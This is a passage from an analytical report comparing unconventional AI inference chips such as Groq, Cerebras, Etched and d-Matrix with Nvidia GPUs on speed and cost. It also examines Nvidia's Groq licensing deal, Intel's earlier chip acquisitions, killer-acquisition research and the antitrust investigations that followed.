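| DEC and PCs | Its chief architect expected pressure from microprocessors | Launched three incompatible PCs | IBM-compatible PCs became the standard | Organisational |
| IBM and PCs | It understood the market and its own slowness | Set up a separate unit, then took back control | It led at first, then lost control of the standard | Organisational, because of shared assets |
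| Intel and RISC | Simpler instructions allowed faster chips | Translated x86 instructions inside the chip | x86 dominated PCs and small servers | Waiting and copying |
| Intel and Itanium | The design needed much better compilers | Backed it as the successor to x86 | AMD's compatible extension won | Caution about unconventional designs |
| Intel and phones | Its chief executive foresaw cheap devices | Refused Apple's price and sold its phone-chip business | ARM-based chips took over | Disruption, along with a bad forecast |
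| Intel and Larrabee | Graphics chips could do other work | Spent about four years on a rival design | It cancelled the graphics card | Uncertain, possibly organisational |

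## Do unconventional chips beat GPUs at inference?

Intel's refusal to make Apple's phone processor was costly because ARM-based chips suited phones better. A leading firm loses much less by passing over a design that is no better than its own. Whether unconventional chips are better than GPUs at inference depends on what a buyer measures. Some produce tokens several times as fast for a single user, but there is much less evidence that they produce them more cheaply or with less electricity.

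### Groq's scheduled processor

Groq's chips keep a model's weights in SRAM instead of HBM, and each chip holds a small slice of them. To produce a token, the chips multiply their slices by the numbers that represent the text so far, exchange results, and repeat for each layer of the model.

The exchanges could easily take longer than the multiplications. In many networks, one chip sends a request to transmit data, another signals that it is ready, and both may have to wait for a free link. Groq's compiler avoids these delays by assigning every transfer a clock cycle in advance, as part of the fixed timetable described earlier. Nvidia, which now sells the design as the Groq 3, says a chip can send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the rest.

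The main drawback is limited memory capacity. The first-generation chip had 230 MB of SRAM, according to damnang2, so a 70 GB model needed 305 chips. That would have left only 0.15 GB free, too little for the 1.3 GB KV cache of a single 4,000-token conversation. The Groq 3 has 500 MB, so the same model needs 140 chips. Nvidia puts 256 of them in a rack, for a total of 128 GB, which is still less than the memory of one B200 GPU. With the model loaded, the rack's SRAM has room for the caches of about 44 conversations of that length.

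The rack also contains 12 TB of ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson write that using SRAM alone was plausible when Groq and Cerebras started, but that language models soon became too large for it and both companies had to add external memory.

Groq's chips also do less arithmetic. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* lists 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a Groq 3, about a quarter of a B200's rate.

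### Cerebras's wafer

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a silicon wafer about 30 cm across and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so data can cross it without passing through slower external connections. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026), Xie, Nanos and Kan describe the current wafer, the WSE-3, as a grid of 84 identical blocks wired together across the gaps where a saw would usually cut. Every wafer has defects, so Cerebras prints 970,000 cores, uses 900,000, and routes data around the faulty ones.

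Each wafer has 44 GB of SRAM, so the 70 GB model needs two wafers, with 18 GB left for caches. In practice, Cerebras has used four wafers for Llama 3 70B, the number the model would need at two bytes per weight.

Cerebras announced the CS-4 in August 2026. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, explain that it uses the same wafer as its predecessor at twice the clock speed. This doubles the memory bandwidth to about 43 petabytes a second, but it also roughly doubles the power, and the capacity is still 44 GB. A better manufacturing process may not add much capacity, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Capacity rose from 18 GB on Cerebras's first wafer to 40 GB on the second, but only to 44 GB on the third.

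Connections between wafers are also slow. A CS-4 wafer can exchange 300 GB a second with the outside, a third of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbours. The factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so any external connections Cerebras added at the edge would also appear in the middle, where they would waste space.

Cerebras therefore gives each wafer some of the model's layers, and only small intermediate results pass from one wafer to the next. Each transfer through the CS-4's network takes about 3 microseconds. With 20 wafers, the transfers would add about 60 microseconds per token, nearly a quarter of the time available at 4,000 tokens a second. A single user also keeps only one wafer busy at a time. To keep all 20 busy, an operator needs at least 20 groups of requests in progress, and their caches take up more of the scarce SRAM.

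### What a million dollars buys

Xie and colleagues roughly compare one wafer with about $1 million of other hardware, either 16 GPUs or about 50 Groq 3 chips. The table uses the older CS-3 system and the B200's specifications. Its last column applies Erdil's formula to a model with one byte per weight.

| About $1 million of hardware | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit operations a second | Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
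|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 B200 GPUs | 2,880 GB | 128 TB/s | 72 quadrillion | 281 users |
| 50 Groq 3 chips | 25 GB | 7,500 TB/s | 60 quadrillion | 4 users |
| 1 Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 15.6 quadrillion | Less than 1 user |

Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations a second, but that figure assumes the wafer can skip seven of every eight multiplications.

On a Cerebras wafer, reading the weights is so fast that arithmetic is the limit even for one user, so batching saves much less than it does on a GPU. (It can still help in practice, by giving the chip something to do during delays.)

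These figures give a rough estimate of what the extra speed costs. Suppose two CS-3 wafers run the 70 GB model at 2,000 tokens a second per user, the speed that Xie and colleagues expect of the CS-3 on leading models. The spare 18 GB is enough for 13 short conversations, so $2 million of hardware would produce 26,000 tokens a second in total. In the earlier example, a B200 served 80 such users and produced about 3,600 tokens a second in total, for about $62,500. A token from the wafers would cost about four and a half times as much, but each user would get tokens about 44 times as fast.

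That could be a good business at the prices AI coding services charge for their fast modes, but it would be a poor way to run an ordinary chatbot. The estimate leaves out electricity and depends heavily on the assumed speed.

### Etched's specialised arithmetic

Etched originally planned to build transformer operations directly into its chip. This would have removed much of a GPU's overhead for instructions and scheduling, but left the chip unable to run other kinds of models. Etched has since moved away from this extreme, and damnang2 reports that Etched's customers are testing models including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

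Etched now puts more emphasis on low voltage. Mujtaba (2026), in *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More*, reports that its chip does arithmetic at half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy per operation varies roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter. However, transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them working in parallel.

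Etched says its chip can sustain 80 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, while many other chips overheat and drop below 50 percent. If a B200 ran at 45 percent of its peak, a chip with the same peak running at 80 percent would do about 1.8 times as much arithmetic. This would help in prefill and large batches, but not in decode for a single user. For decode, Etched combines SRAM and HBM in a pool that many chips share. Using HBM avoids Groq's capacity problem but leaves Etched exposed to the HBM shortage. Etched's performance figures come from the company itself.

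### Taalas's fixed weights

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuitry. If a weight is always 5, the chip doesn't need to fetch it from memory or use a general multiplier. It can add the incoming number to four times itself, which takes much simpler hardware. The chip still needs memory for the KV cache, because that changes with every conversation.

But the owner of a fixed-weight chip can't load a different model. Suppose a GPU stays useful for four years, but developers replace the model after one. A fixed-weight chip at the same price would have to produce four times as many tokens a year to match the GPU's hardware cost per token. Large models are harder still, because each would have to be split across many chips, and the factory would have to make a different version of the chip for each part. The approach is better suited to small models that rarely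 change, such as one that controls a toy.

### Computing inside memory

Most chips move numbers from SRAM to separate multipliers. d-Matrix builds multipliers into the SRAM, so the weights hardly have to move. Each of its Corsair cards combines 2 GB of this memory with 256 GB of LPDDR5X, a cheap, low-power memory common in phones.

d-Matrix claims that one rack can run Llama 3 70B at 30,000 tokens a second, with 2 milliseconds per token, according to Huxiu. That implies 60 users at 500 tokens a second each. The rack has 128 GB of SRAM, so the model fits in fast memory if each weight takes one byte.

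A larger model would have to use the slower memory. Ma and Patterson's figures for a slightly older type of memory imply that 256 GB could supply about 0.8 TB a second. At that rate, reading 70 GB from one card would take about 86 milliseconds, ten times as long as on a B200. d-Matrix therefore gives up either capacity or speed, depending on which memory holds the model.

Other designs put small processors inside ordinary memory chips. Ma and Patterson think this works poorly in data centres, because software has to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. A 70 GB model would need more than 1,000 pieces. They prefer to put a separate processor next to the memory, which allows pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so the same model needs only three to five. Their objection applies only partly to d-Matrix, which puts multipliers in SRAM on a processor chip.

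Fractile, a start-up that also mixes memory with computing circuits, claims it could make inference 25 times as fast at a tenth of the cost. Huxiu expects Fractile's chips around 2027 and notes that such figures rest largely on design targets, early tests or simulations.

### Analogue and physics-based computing

An analogue chip stores a weight as a physical property, such as how easily a component conducts electricity. To calculate 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, it applies voltages of 2 and 4 units to components with conductances of 3 and 5. The resulting currents of 6 and 20 add up to 26 in a shared wire. The chip multiplies and adds in one step, without fetching the weights.

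Analogue in-memory computing gives up precision. If both conductances drift up by 5 percent, the answer rises from 26 to 27.3, and the error can carry over into later layers. The chip also spends energy converting currents back into digital numbers. damnang2 attributes its commercial failure to this loss of accuracy, which is why d-Matrix chose digital circuits. Physics-based machines like Naveen Rao's are still years away.

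### What independent tests have found

MLPerf, the industry's best-known set of AI speed tests, is little help in comparing these designs with GPUs. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that the April 2026 round of MLPerf's inference test (v6.0) covered chips from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) names the same three companies for the September round.

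SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, which tests hardware at many speeds per user. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) lists only GPUs among the chips tested by August 2026, with Google's TPUs due later that year.

InferenceX shows that GPUs lose much of their total output when they serve each user at high speed. In one configuration, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, according to *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026). But they also found that new software can make GPUs much faster. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs and loses time starting and stopping each one. TileRT, a software system for Nvidia's GPUs, compiles all of decode into one program that keeps running.

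| Tester | Hardware | Model and task | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, with ordinary software | GLM-5.1, 8,000-token prompt | 181 |
| SemiAnalysis | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | GLM-5.1, 8,000-token prompt | 340 |
| SemiAnalysis | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | GLM-5.1, 1,000-token prompt | 494 |
| Artificial Analysis | Groq 3 system in an Nvidia data centre | Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt | 3,431 |

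GLM-5.1 has 744 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, about 42 GB at one byte each. Gemma uses all of its weights, which take up 31 GB at the same precision, so the two models read fairly similar amounts of data per token. On that basis, the Groq system was about ten times as fast as TileRT with the 8,000-token prompt. A full rack of 256 Groq chips would also cost about ten times as much as eight B200s, at the prices in the earlier comparison. A buyer would need to know how many users the rack can serve at full speed, but the published result gives the speed for only one user.

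TileRT currently serves one user at a time on each eight-GPU server, so its tokens are expensive too. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for their fast services. They could convert some of their existing GPUs instead of buying a new kind of chip, and can convert them back if demand falls.

Cerebras was also faster than GPUs on Llama 4 Maverick. damnang2 gives its speed as 2,522 tokens a second per user, compared with the 1,038 that Nvidia published for its DGX B200 system.

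Reading from memory takes up surprisingly little of the fastest systems' time. If all 256 chips in a Groq rack read their slices of Gemma at once, they would finish in about a microsecond, but each token took 291 microseconds. Most of that time probably went to other delays, including passing results between chips, which supports Erdil's argument about communication. Cerebras likewise advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but claims at most 30 times the speed.

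**Cost per token.** SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user, with 8,000-token prompts, costs $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $2.10 on the larger GB300 system. In a test that replays long sessions with a coding agent, none of the four GPU systems with results reached that speed on this model. Work like this is the clearest opportunity for unconventional chips, although GPUs did reach 200 tokens a second on Qwen3.5, a smaller model. The results don't include a comparable cost for Groq or Cerebras.

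Results for output per kilowatt are even harder to compare. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation in a new MLPerf test. LG's AI research group found that a chip from FuriosaAI, a Korean start-up, delivered 2.25 times a GPU's performance per watt on LG's own model. A customer's measurement like this is more useful than a company's forecast, but FuriosaAI's chip uses HBM, so the result is weak evidence about Groq or Cerebras.

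Nvidia forecasts that adding Groq chips to its Rubin GPUs will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for very large models. daily.dev notes that the baseline is Nvidia's older GB200 system at 400 tokens a second per user. GPUs produce very little at such speeds, so almost any faster chip would look many times better. The gap between generations of GPUs also widens at higher speeds. In InferenceX, a GB300 system had 20 times the output of older H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, but 100 times at 120.

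### Why systems pair different chips

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so an operator can give each stage to a different chip, which Sankaralingam estimates could roughly double output. There are three main ways to divide the work:

- **Prefill and decode.** A GPU reads the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends it to a second chip that writes the answer. A 42.9 GB cache, the size for 128,000 tokens in the earlier example, would take 143 milliseconds to reach a CS-4 wafer. A model with a tenfold smaller cache would cut that to 14.
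- **Attention and feed-forward layers.** Attention is the step in which a model looks back at earlier text, using each user's own cache. The feed-forward step uses weights that all users share. jianyuh (2026), in *Nvidia Inference*, explains that larger batches make the feed-forward step more efficient but barely help attention. Nvidia's combined system can therefore keep attention on GPUs, which have room for the caches, and give the feed-forward step to Groq chips.
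- **Drafting and checking.** In speculative decoding, Groq chips can run the small model that guesses and GPUs the large one that checks.

The second method requires very fast connections. If a model has 60 attention layers and produces 2,000 tokens a second, each layer has about 8 microseconds for all its work, including sending data to the other chip and back. Two transfers of 3 microseconds each would use most of that time.

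Nvidia has also designed a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX. It announced the chip in 2025 with GDDR memory, which is slower than HBM (More Than Moore, *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*). Intel and the start-up SambaNova propose using GPUs for prefill, SambaNova's chips for decode, and ordinary processors for the programs an AI agent uses.

An unconventional chip for decode, the stage that generates the answer, can make GPUs more valuable. Suppose a GPU takes 3 seconds to read a prompt, a stage called prefill, and the answer is 5,000 tokens long. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 53 seconds, and prefill is 6 percent of that. At the Groq system's 3,431 tokens a second, the wait falls to about 4.5 seconds, and prefill is two-thirds of it. Buyers of fast decode then have a good reason to buy faster prefill too.

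The same chip can also take sales from GPUs. If a service uses 30 GPUs for prefill and 70 for decode, moving all decode to other chips leaves it needing only 30 GPUs, and usage would have to grow more than threefold before it needed 100 again. The method that keeps attention on GPUs is safer for Nvidia, because every token still requires both chips. The partner doesn't have to be an Nvidia GPU, however, since Cerebras is working with AMD and with Amazon's Trainium chips. SambaNova's chip can also handle prefill itself, according to ABI Research, which would make it a direct rival.

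Pairing one kind of chip for prefill with another for decode makes a data centre less flexible. Suppose it has 1,000 chips for each job, enough to handle 1,000 requests a minute. If answers become twice as long, the decode chips can handle only 500 requests a minute, and half the prefill chips are idle. An operator with 2,000 GPUs that were equally good at both jobs could move a third of the prefill group to decode and handle 667. Xie and colleagues point out that the balance between prefill and decode has already shifted more than once. Reasoning models increased the work in decode by writing longer answers, and AI agents then reduced the work in prefill by reusing caches from earlier steps.

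### Larger models and longer conversations

The 70 GB model is small by current standards. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion take up about 1,400 GB. The table shows how many chips the weights alone would need.

| Chip, with its fast memory | 70 GB model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Groq chip, 230 MB | 305 | 3,479 | 6,087 |
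| Groq 3, 500 MB | 140 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| d-Matrix card, 2 GB of SRAM | 35 | 400 | 700 |
| Cerebras wafer, 44 GB | 2 | 19 | 32 |
| B200 GPU, 180 GB | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Real systems need more. For example, Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight B200s. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at least about 20 wafers for conversations of up to a million tokens, or about 40 to handle 256 such requests at once. A buyer would have to spend more than $20 million to run the model at all.

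Long conversations are already common. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding tools, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service supported in May 2026. Five GB300 racks cost about as much as 24 of Cerebras's CS-3 systems and have nearly 100 times as much fast memory.

Model developers are reducing this problem by compressing caches. Xie and colleagues think DeepSeek V4's compression could make Cerebras attractive even for models with more than a trillion parameters, if there are enough users. Artificial Analysis also found that the Groq system ran Gemma at least as fast with 100,000-token prompts as with 10,000-token ones, but Gemma is small enough to leave most of a rack's SRAM free for the cache.

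### Changing model designs

To run a new type of model, a GPU needs new software, while a Groq chip needs a new timetable, which its compiler may not produce efficiently. An Etched chip may lack the circuits for it, and a Taalas chip couldn't run even a retrained version of the model it was built for.

TileRT has a similar weakness, even though it runs on GPUs. Its developers have to plan each model's calculations in detail, and a change in how the model handles attention can undo much of that work. In August 2026 its public version supported only a few models, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old. AI coding tools could shorten the work, but Shan and colleagues think unfamiliar designs still need experts.

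A very large customer can reduce the risk by adapting its models to the chip. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to develop some models, such as the fast coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, with Cerebras's wafer in mind. Most buyers can't do this and have to use whatever models other developers release.

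## Can an established firm buy or copy the new approach in time?

The fastest system in the single-user tests above is an Nvidia product, but a start-up designed the chip. A leading firm can profit from an approach it didn't invent if it copies or buys the approach before competitors take the customers. Nvidia bought Groq's technology, and it may have copied an earlier idea from Google.

### Nvidia's matrix units

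An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in one step. Neural networks use this step mostly to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 steps. In May 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, its first GPU with matrix units, which it calls tensor cores. Each unit does all 64 steps in one clock cycle, and the chip has 640 units. At 1.53 billion cycles a second, the units can do about 125 trillion multiplications and additions a second, roughly eight times as many as the chip's ordinary cores can do on 32-bit numbers.

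Google had built a matrix unit first. It began using its first TPU in 2015 and revealed it in May 2016, a year before Nvidia announced the V100.

The dates suggest that Nvidia copied Google, but they don't prove it. If the V100 took the usual three years or so to develop, Nvidia began work before Google revealed the TPU, though it could still have added the matrix units late or heard about Google's chip informally. The designs also had different purposes. The first TPU only ran trained models and used 8-bit whole numbers, while the V100's matrix units used 16-bit numbers with fractions, which suit training. Google didn't announce a TPU for training until a week after Nvidia announced the V100. Both companies could see that matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's running time, so they may have reached the same solution independently.

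Whatever its origin, the matrix unit was easy to fit into a GPU. It was closer to a new component than a new arrangement of parts, because Nvidia could keep its memory system, scheduling hardware and CUDA. Groq's compiler-scheduled design would have been much harder to add.

### How Groq's chip became an Nvidia product

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016. In 2025, the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion, up from $2.8 billion in August 2024 (Çıtak, 2025). The investors included BlackRock, Samsung and Cisco (Groq, 2025).

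Three months later, on 24 December 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced a licensing deal. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would use Groq's design in future products and that Groq would continue as an independent company under a new chief executive. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still license the technology to others. But Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other important employees moved to Nvidia.

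Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, its rack of 256 Groq chips, on 16 March 2026, less than 12 weeks after the deal. Full production followed in August. Designing a chip from scratch takes longer than that, so Groq had probably done most of the work before the deal.

Nvidia (2026) named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt the rack and said Groq planned to be another early customer. It named no hyperscaler. Full production shows that Nvidia can make the rack, but these two customers are weak evidence of how many companies want it.

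Nvidia paid billions for Groq's technology and staff, and the deal turned a rival chip designer into a customer. Groq now sells computing services that run partly on Nvidia hardware. Groq (2026) announced in August that it was raising $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia planning to take part. It operates 13 data centres and expects to expand from 54 megawatts to more than 200 in 2027. The new valuation is about half the one before the deal, but the two are hard to compare because of what Nvidia bought in between.

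### What Nvidia paid for

News reports put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts it at $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. A quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) shows that the company still owed almost all of the $4 billion at the end of April. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the $20 billion may include the cost of hiring Groq's staff, but this is uncertain.

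Nvidia got technology and employees from Groq, but no shares in the company, existing products or customer contracts. In its accounts, Nvidia values the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It records another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price left over after a buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development.

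Nvidia's estimate implies that recreating the technology would have cost only about 15 percent of the price. The rest of the price bought experienced engineers and saved the years copying would have taken. It may also have removed a competitor, but the accounts can't show how much that was worth to Nvidia, because goodwill combines everything the buyer hasn't valued separately. The whole price equaled about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit in fiscal 2026, so even a modest threat to GPU sales could have justified it.

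### Why Nvidia waited until 2025

Nvidia may have overlooked Groq's design for years, waited sensibly until customers wanted it, or bought it to keep business from a rival.

Nvidia had plenty of warning. A letter to Nvidia from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) quotes a Groq investor who said in February 2024, almost two years before the deal, that customers found Groq's chips faster and cheaper than anything Nvidia sold. The investor had an interest in saying so, but the claim was public. Sankaralingam's criticism of the industry for selling one kind of chip for both prefill and decode also supports the idea that Nvidia misjudged the design. But Nvidia announced its own specialised prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, before it licensed Groq's technology, so it had already accepted that one kind of GPU might not be best for all inference. It could still have underestimated the demand for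 fast decode.

If Nvidia could have bought Groq at its 2024 valuation of $2.8 billion, it would have saved about $14 billion, but it would have had to pick Groq from a crowded field. Suppose Nvidia had bought one start-up for $2.8 billion and, if it chose wrongly, still had to pay $17 billion for the right one later. Buying early would have been cheaper on average only if its chance of choosing correctly was above about one in six. A real offer would probably have had to exceed the valuation, which would raise that threshold a little. Nvidia also had less reason to buy in 2024 because many of the coding agents that now benefit from fast decode did not exist yet.

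The best evidence for pre-emption concerns OpenAI. Senators Warren and Blumenthal cite a report that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some inference and that Nvidia's deal with Groq ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. If Nvidia knew about the talks, it had a reason to pay more than Groq's chips would earn. The licence is non-exclusive, which seems to weaken the case for pre-emption because other firms could still license the design. But the senators argue that a licence is worth much less to those firms now that Nvidia has hired the people who would have improved the design.

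Customers can still use other fast chips, including Cerebras's, but Nvidia may be trying to remove another alternative. The Next Web reports that Nvidia is in talks with Rebellions, a Korean company that also makes inference chips.

The most plausible explanation is that Nvidia waited while few customers wanted very fast decode, then paid a high price when an important customer was considering a rival. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Nvidia's internal records could change the picture:

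- Engineers' reports from before 2025 that dismissed the chip for its small memory, without considering its speed per user, would suggest that Nvidia had overlooked the design's main strength.
- Accurate predictions of its speed, with advice to wait for demand, would support rational waiting.
- A valuation of the deal that counted the GPU sales it would protect would support pre-emption. So would evidence that Nvidia approached Groq because of OpenAI's interest.

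### Intel bought two companies and still fell behind

Intel acquired unconventional AI chips much earlier than Nvidia did, by buying Nervana and then Habana, an Israeli start-up.

| | Nervana | Habana | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Intel | Intel | Nvidia |
| Date | August 2016 | December 2019 | December 2025 |
| Price | About $408 million (estimate) | About $2 billion | $17 billion for a licence and staff |
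| State of the chip | Still in development | First chips already announced | Design probably almost finished |
| What followed | Intel dropped Nervana's training chip in early 2020 | Intel missed its sales target for 2024 | Full production after eight months |

Intel took more than three years to bring Nervana's chips to market, then almost immediately chose Habana's competing design instead. Naveen Rao, a co-founder of Nervana who now runs Unconventional AI, left Intel soon afterwards. Habana's chips, called Gaudi, lasted longer, but Intel missed its target of selling more than $500 million of them in 2024. That target was less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $115 billion in roughly the same year. Intel blamed the shortfall on the change from one generation of Gaudi to the next and on software that customers found hard to use.

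Intel had little AI-chip business to protect and paid twice to enter the market, so its experience is hard to explain as reluctance to replace old products. Its change of direction and software problems fit the organisational account better. They also fit Teece's argument about complementary assets, because Intel was strong in factories and PC processors, while AI customers wanted mature AI software. Its AI chips may also have been less competitive than GPUs.

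Nvidia started with advantages over Intel. Groq's design was further along than Nervana's, and Nvidia can sell it together with GPUs to data centres that already use Nvidia's software. But Groq's chip still needs its own compiler, and eight months is too short to tell whether Nvidia can keep improving an unfamiliar design, since Intel's problems with Nervana took years to become clear. The next generation of Groq chips will be a better test, especially if the engineers who came from Groq have left by then.

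Intel later considered a third purchase. Goldman reported in January 2026 that Intel had signed a term sheet, an outline of a possible deal, to acquire SambaNova. The talks stalled, and Intel instead invested in SambaNova and became its partner. Qualcomm has reportedly discussed buying Tenstorrent, another AI-chip start-up, but those talks may also end without a purchase.

### Purchases that end a rival's project

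A firm can also buy a promising product and stop developing it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) call such deals killer acquisitions. The firm has less to gain from developing a product that would replace its own sales (Arrow's replacement effect), but buying it prevents a rival from selling it (pre-emption).

Cunningham and colleagues studied drug companies because industry records show whether work on a drug continued after a takeover. Buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if they already had one that treated the same condition in the same way. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left. The researchers estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a potential competitor to stop its product from being developed. These deals were especially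 common just below the size at which a buyer had to notify competition authorities.

The Groq deal doesn't fit this definition, because Nvidia put the chip into production. But customers can lose the benefits of competition even if the product survives. An independent Groq might have kept designing chips and undercut Nvidia's prices. Now Nvidia sets the price of its version and decides how closely that version depends on GPUs.

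A cancelled product is not enough to identify a killer acquisition either. In 2025 AMD hired a team of engineers from Untether AI, a Canadian maker of inference chips, and Untether stopped supplying its products. AMD may just have wanted good engineers from a struggling company. A similar study of AI chips would need to know which projects would have continued without a deal, and chipmakers publish much less about unfinished products than drug companies do.

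### Mergers among disk-drive makers

The founder of one disk drive maker told Igami and Uetake that most mergers in the industry happened "to kill competitors". Their 2016 working paper simulates how the industry would have developed from 1996 to 2015 under different merger rules. In each period, one randomly chosen firm can leave the industry, invest in better production, propose a merger or do nothing.

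In the model, a firm that buys another gets the more productive of the two firms' methods, plus an improvement of random size from combining their engineers. The merger also removes a competitor. Firms become much more likely to innovate as the number of competing firms rises from one to three, but beyond that the effect of adding more is smaller and varies.

Blocking mergers helps customers by keeping more firms in the market. But firms also invest, or stay in business, partly because they hope to be bought, so a strict rule can reduce competition and innovation years before it blocks a merger. In Igami and Uetake's working paper, the best fixed rule was to block mergers once five or fewer firms remained. The version they published in 2020 concluded that the usual practice of blocking them at three or fewer was about right. The working paper found little difference between the two rules,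 but much greater harm from allowing mergers that leave only one or two firms.

Neither threshold transfers directly to AI chips. Disk-drive makers sold very similar products, while AI chips differ greatly from one another. The number of firms is also a poor measure of competition in this market, because Warren and Blumenthal put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at about 90 percent. Ten small rivals might together limit Nvidia's prices less than one large rival would.

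### Investigations of the Groq deal

A company normally has to report a large merger to American competition authorities, which can try to block it. Licensing another firm's technology and hiring its staff may avoid this step. In January 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the agency would investigate such deals, and in February Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) asked the FTC and the Justice Department not to let technology companies escape review this way.

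In March, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They pointed out that Nvidia had made a similar deal in September 2025 with Enfabrica, whose technology connects large numbers of AI chips. According to the Miami Herald, Nvidia replied that it "did not acquire Groq" and that Groq remained an independent business.

The Justice Department is investigating the same question. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the department began investigating soon after the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a fuller account in Chinese, adds that the department has reached no conclusion and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

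The law is less clear than either side suggests. The Next Web notes that merger rules generally depend on a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence leaves Groq's owners in control of the company. But under federal regulations quoted by the senators, authorities must look at the substance of a transaction if its form was meant to avoid the law. The Justice Department would therefore need evidence of why Nvidia chose this structure. A buyer can have innocent reasons to license technology and hire staff instead of acquiring a company, such as leaving behind parts of the business it doesn't want. European authorities may have even more difficulty, because neither a licence nor hiring clearly counts as a merger under their rules.

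### Do buyouts encourage start-ups?

Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal a prime example of a system that rewards entrepreneurs. Investors do have more reason to fund a start-up when they can expect a large company to buy it if it succeeds.

The earlier example of the chip monopolist, in which a new method cuts the cost of a chip from 60 to 50, shows what buyers stand to gain or lose. The table measures buyers' benefit as what the chips are worth to them minus what they pay.

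| Outcome | Price | Chips sold | Buyers' benefit | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents the method | 80 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| A start-up invents it and competes | Just under 60 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| The monopolist buys the start-up | 75 | 25 | 312.5 | 625 |

A buyout is better for customers than no invention but much worse than competition. Suppose the start-up is certain to succeed if its founders can sell it to the monopolist, but might never exist if they can't. Banning the sale would help customers on average if the start-up had more than about a 19 percent chance of appearing anyway. If the authorities cared as much about profits as about customers, the chance would have to exceed about 56 percent. The example leaves out research costs, and the real chance for AI-chip start-ups is unknown.

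Investors and executives say the Groq deal has made funding easier. An analyst told Goldman that d-Matrix, which had raised money at a $2 billion valuation the month before, would probably be worth much more in its next round. Matt Murphy of the investment firm Menlo Ventures said many investors had given up on chips 10 or 15 years ago because development was so expensive and the prospects so uncertain. A $17 billion deal could plausibly change their minds. It could also influence what start-ups build, since a chip that works alongside GPUs is easier to sell to Nvidia than one intended to replace them.

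The argument also depends on who gets the money. Former Groq engineers sued the company's board in October 2026, alleging that it handed Nvidia the technology and the team while withholding billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). If a court agrees, engineers may be less willing to accept start-up shares in place of a higher salary, even if founders and investors still expect to make a fortune from a sale.

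## Are start-ups or large customers taking Nvidia's sales?

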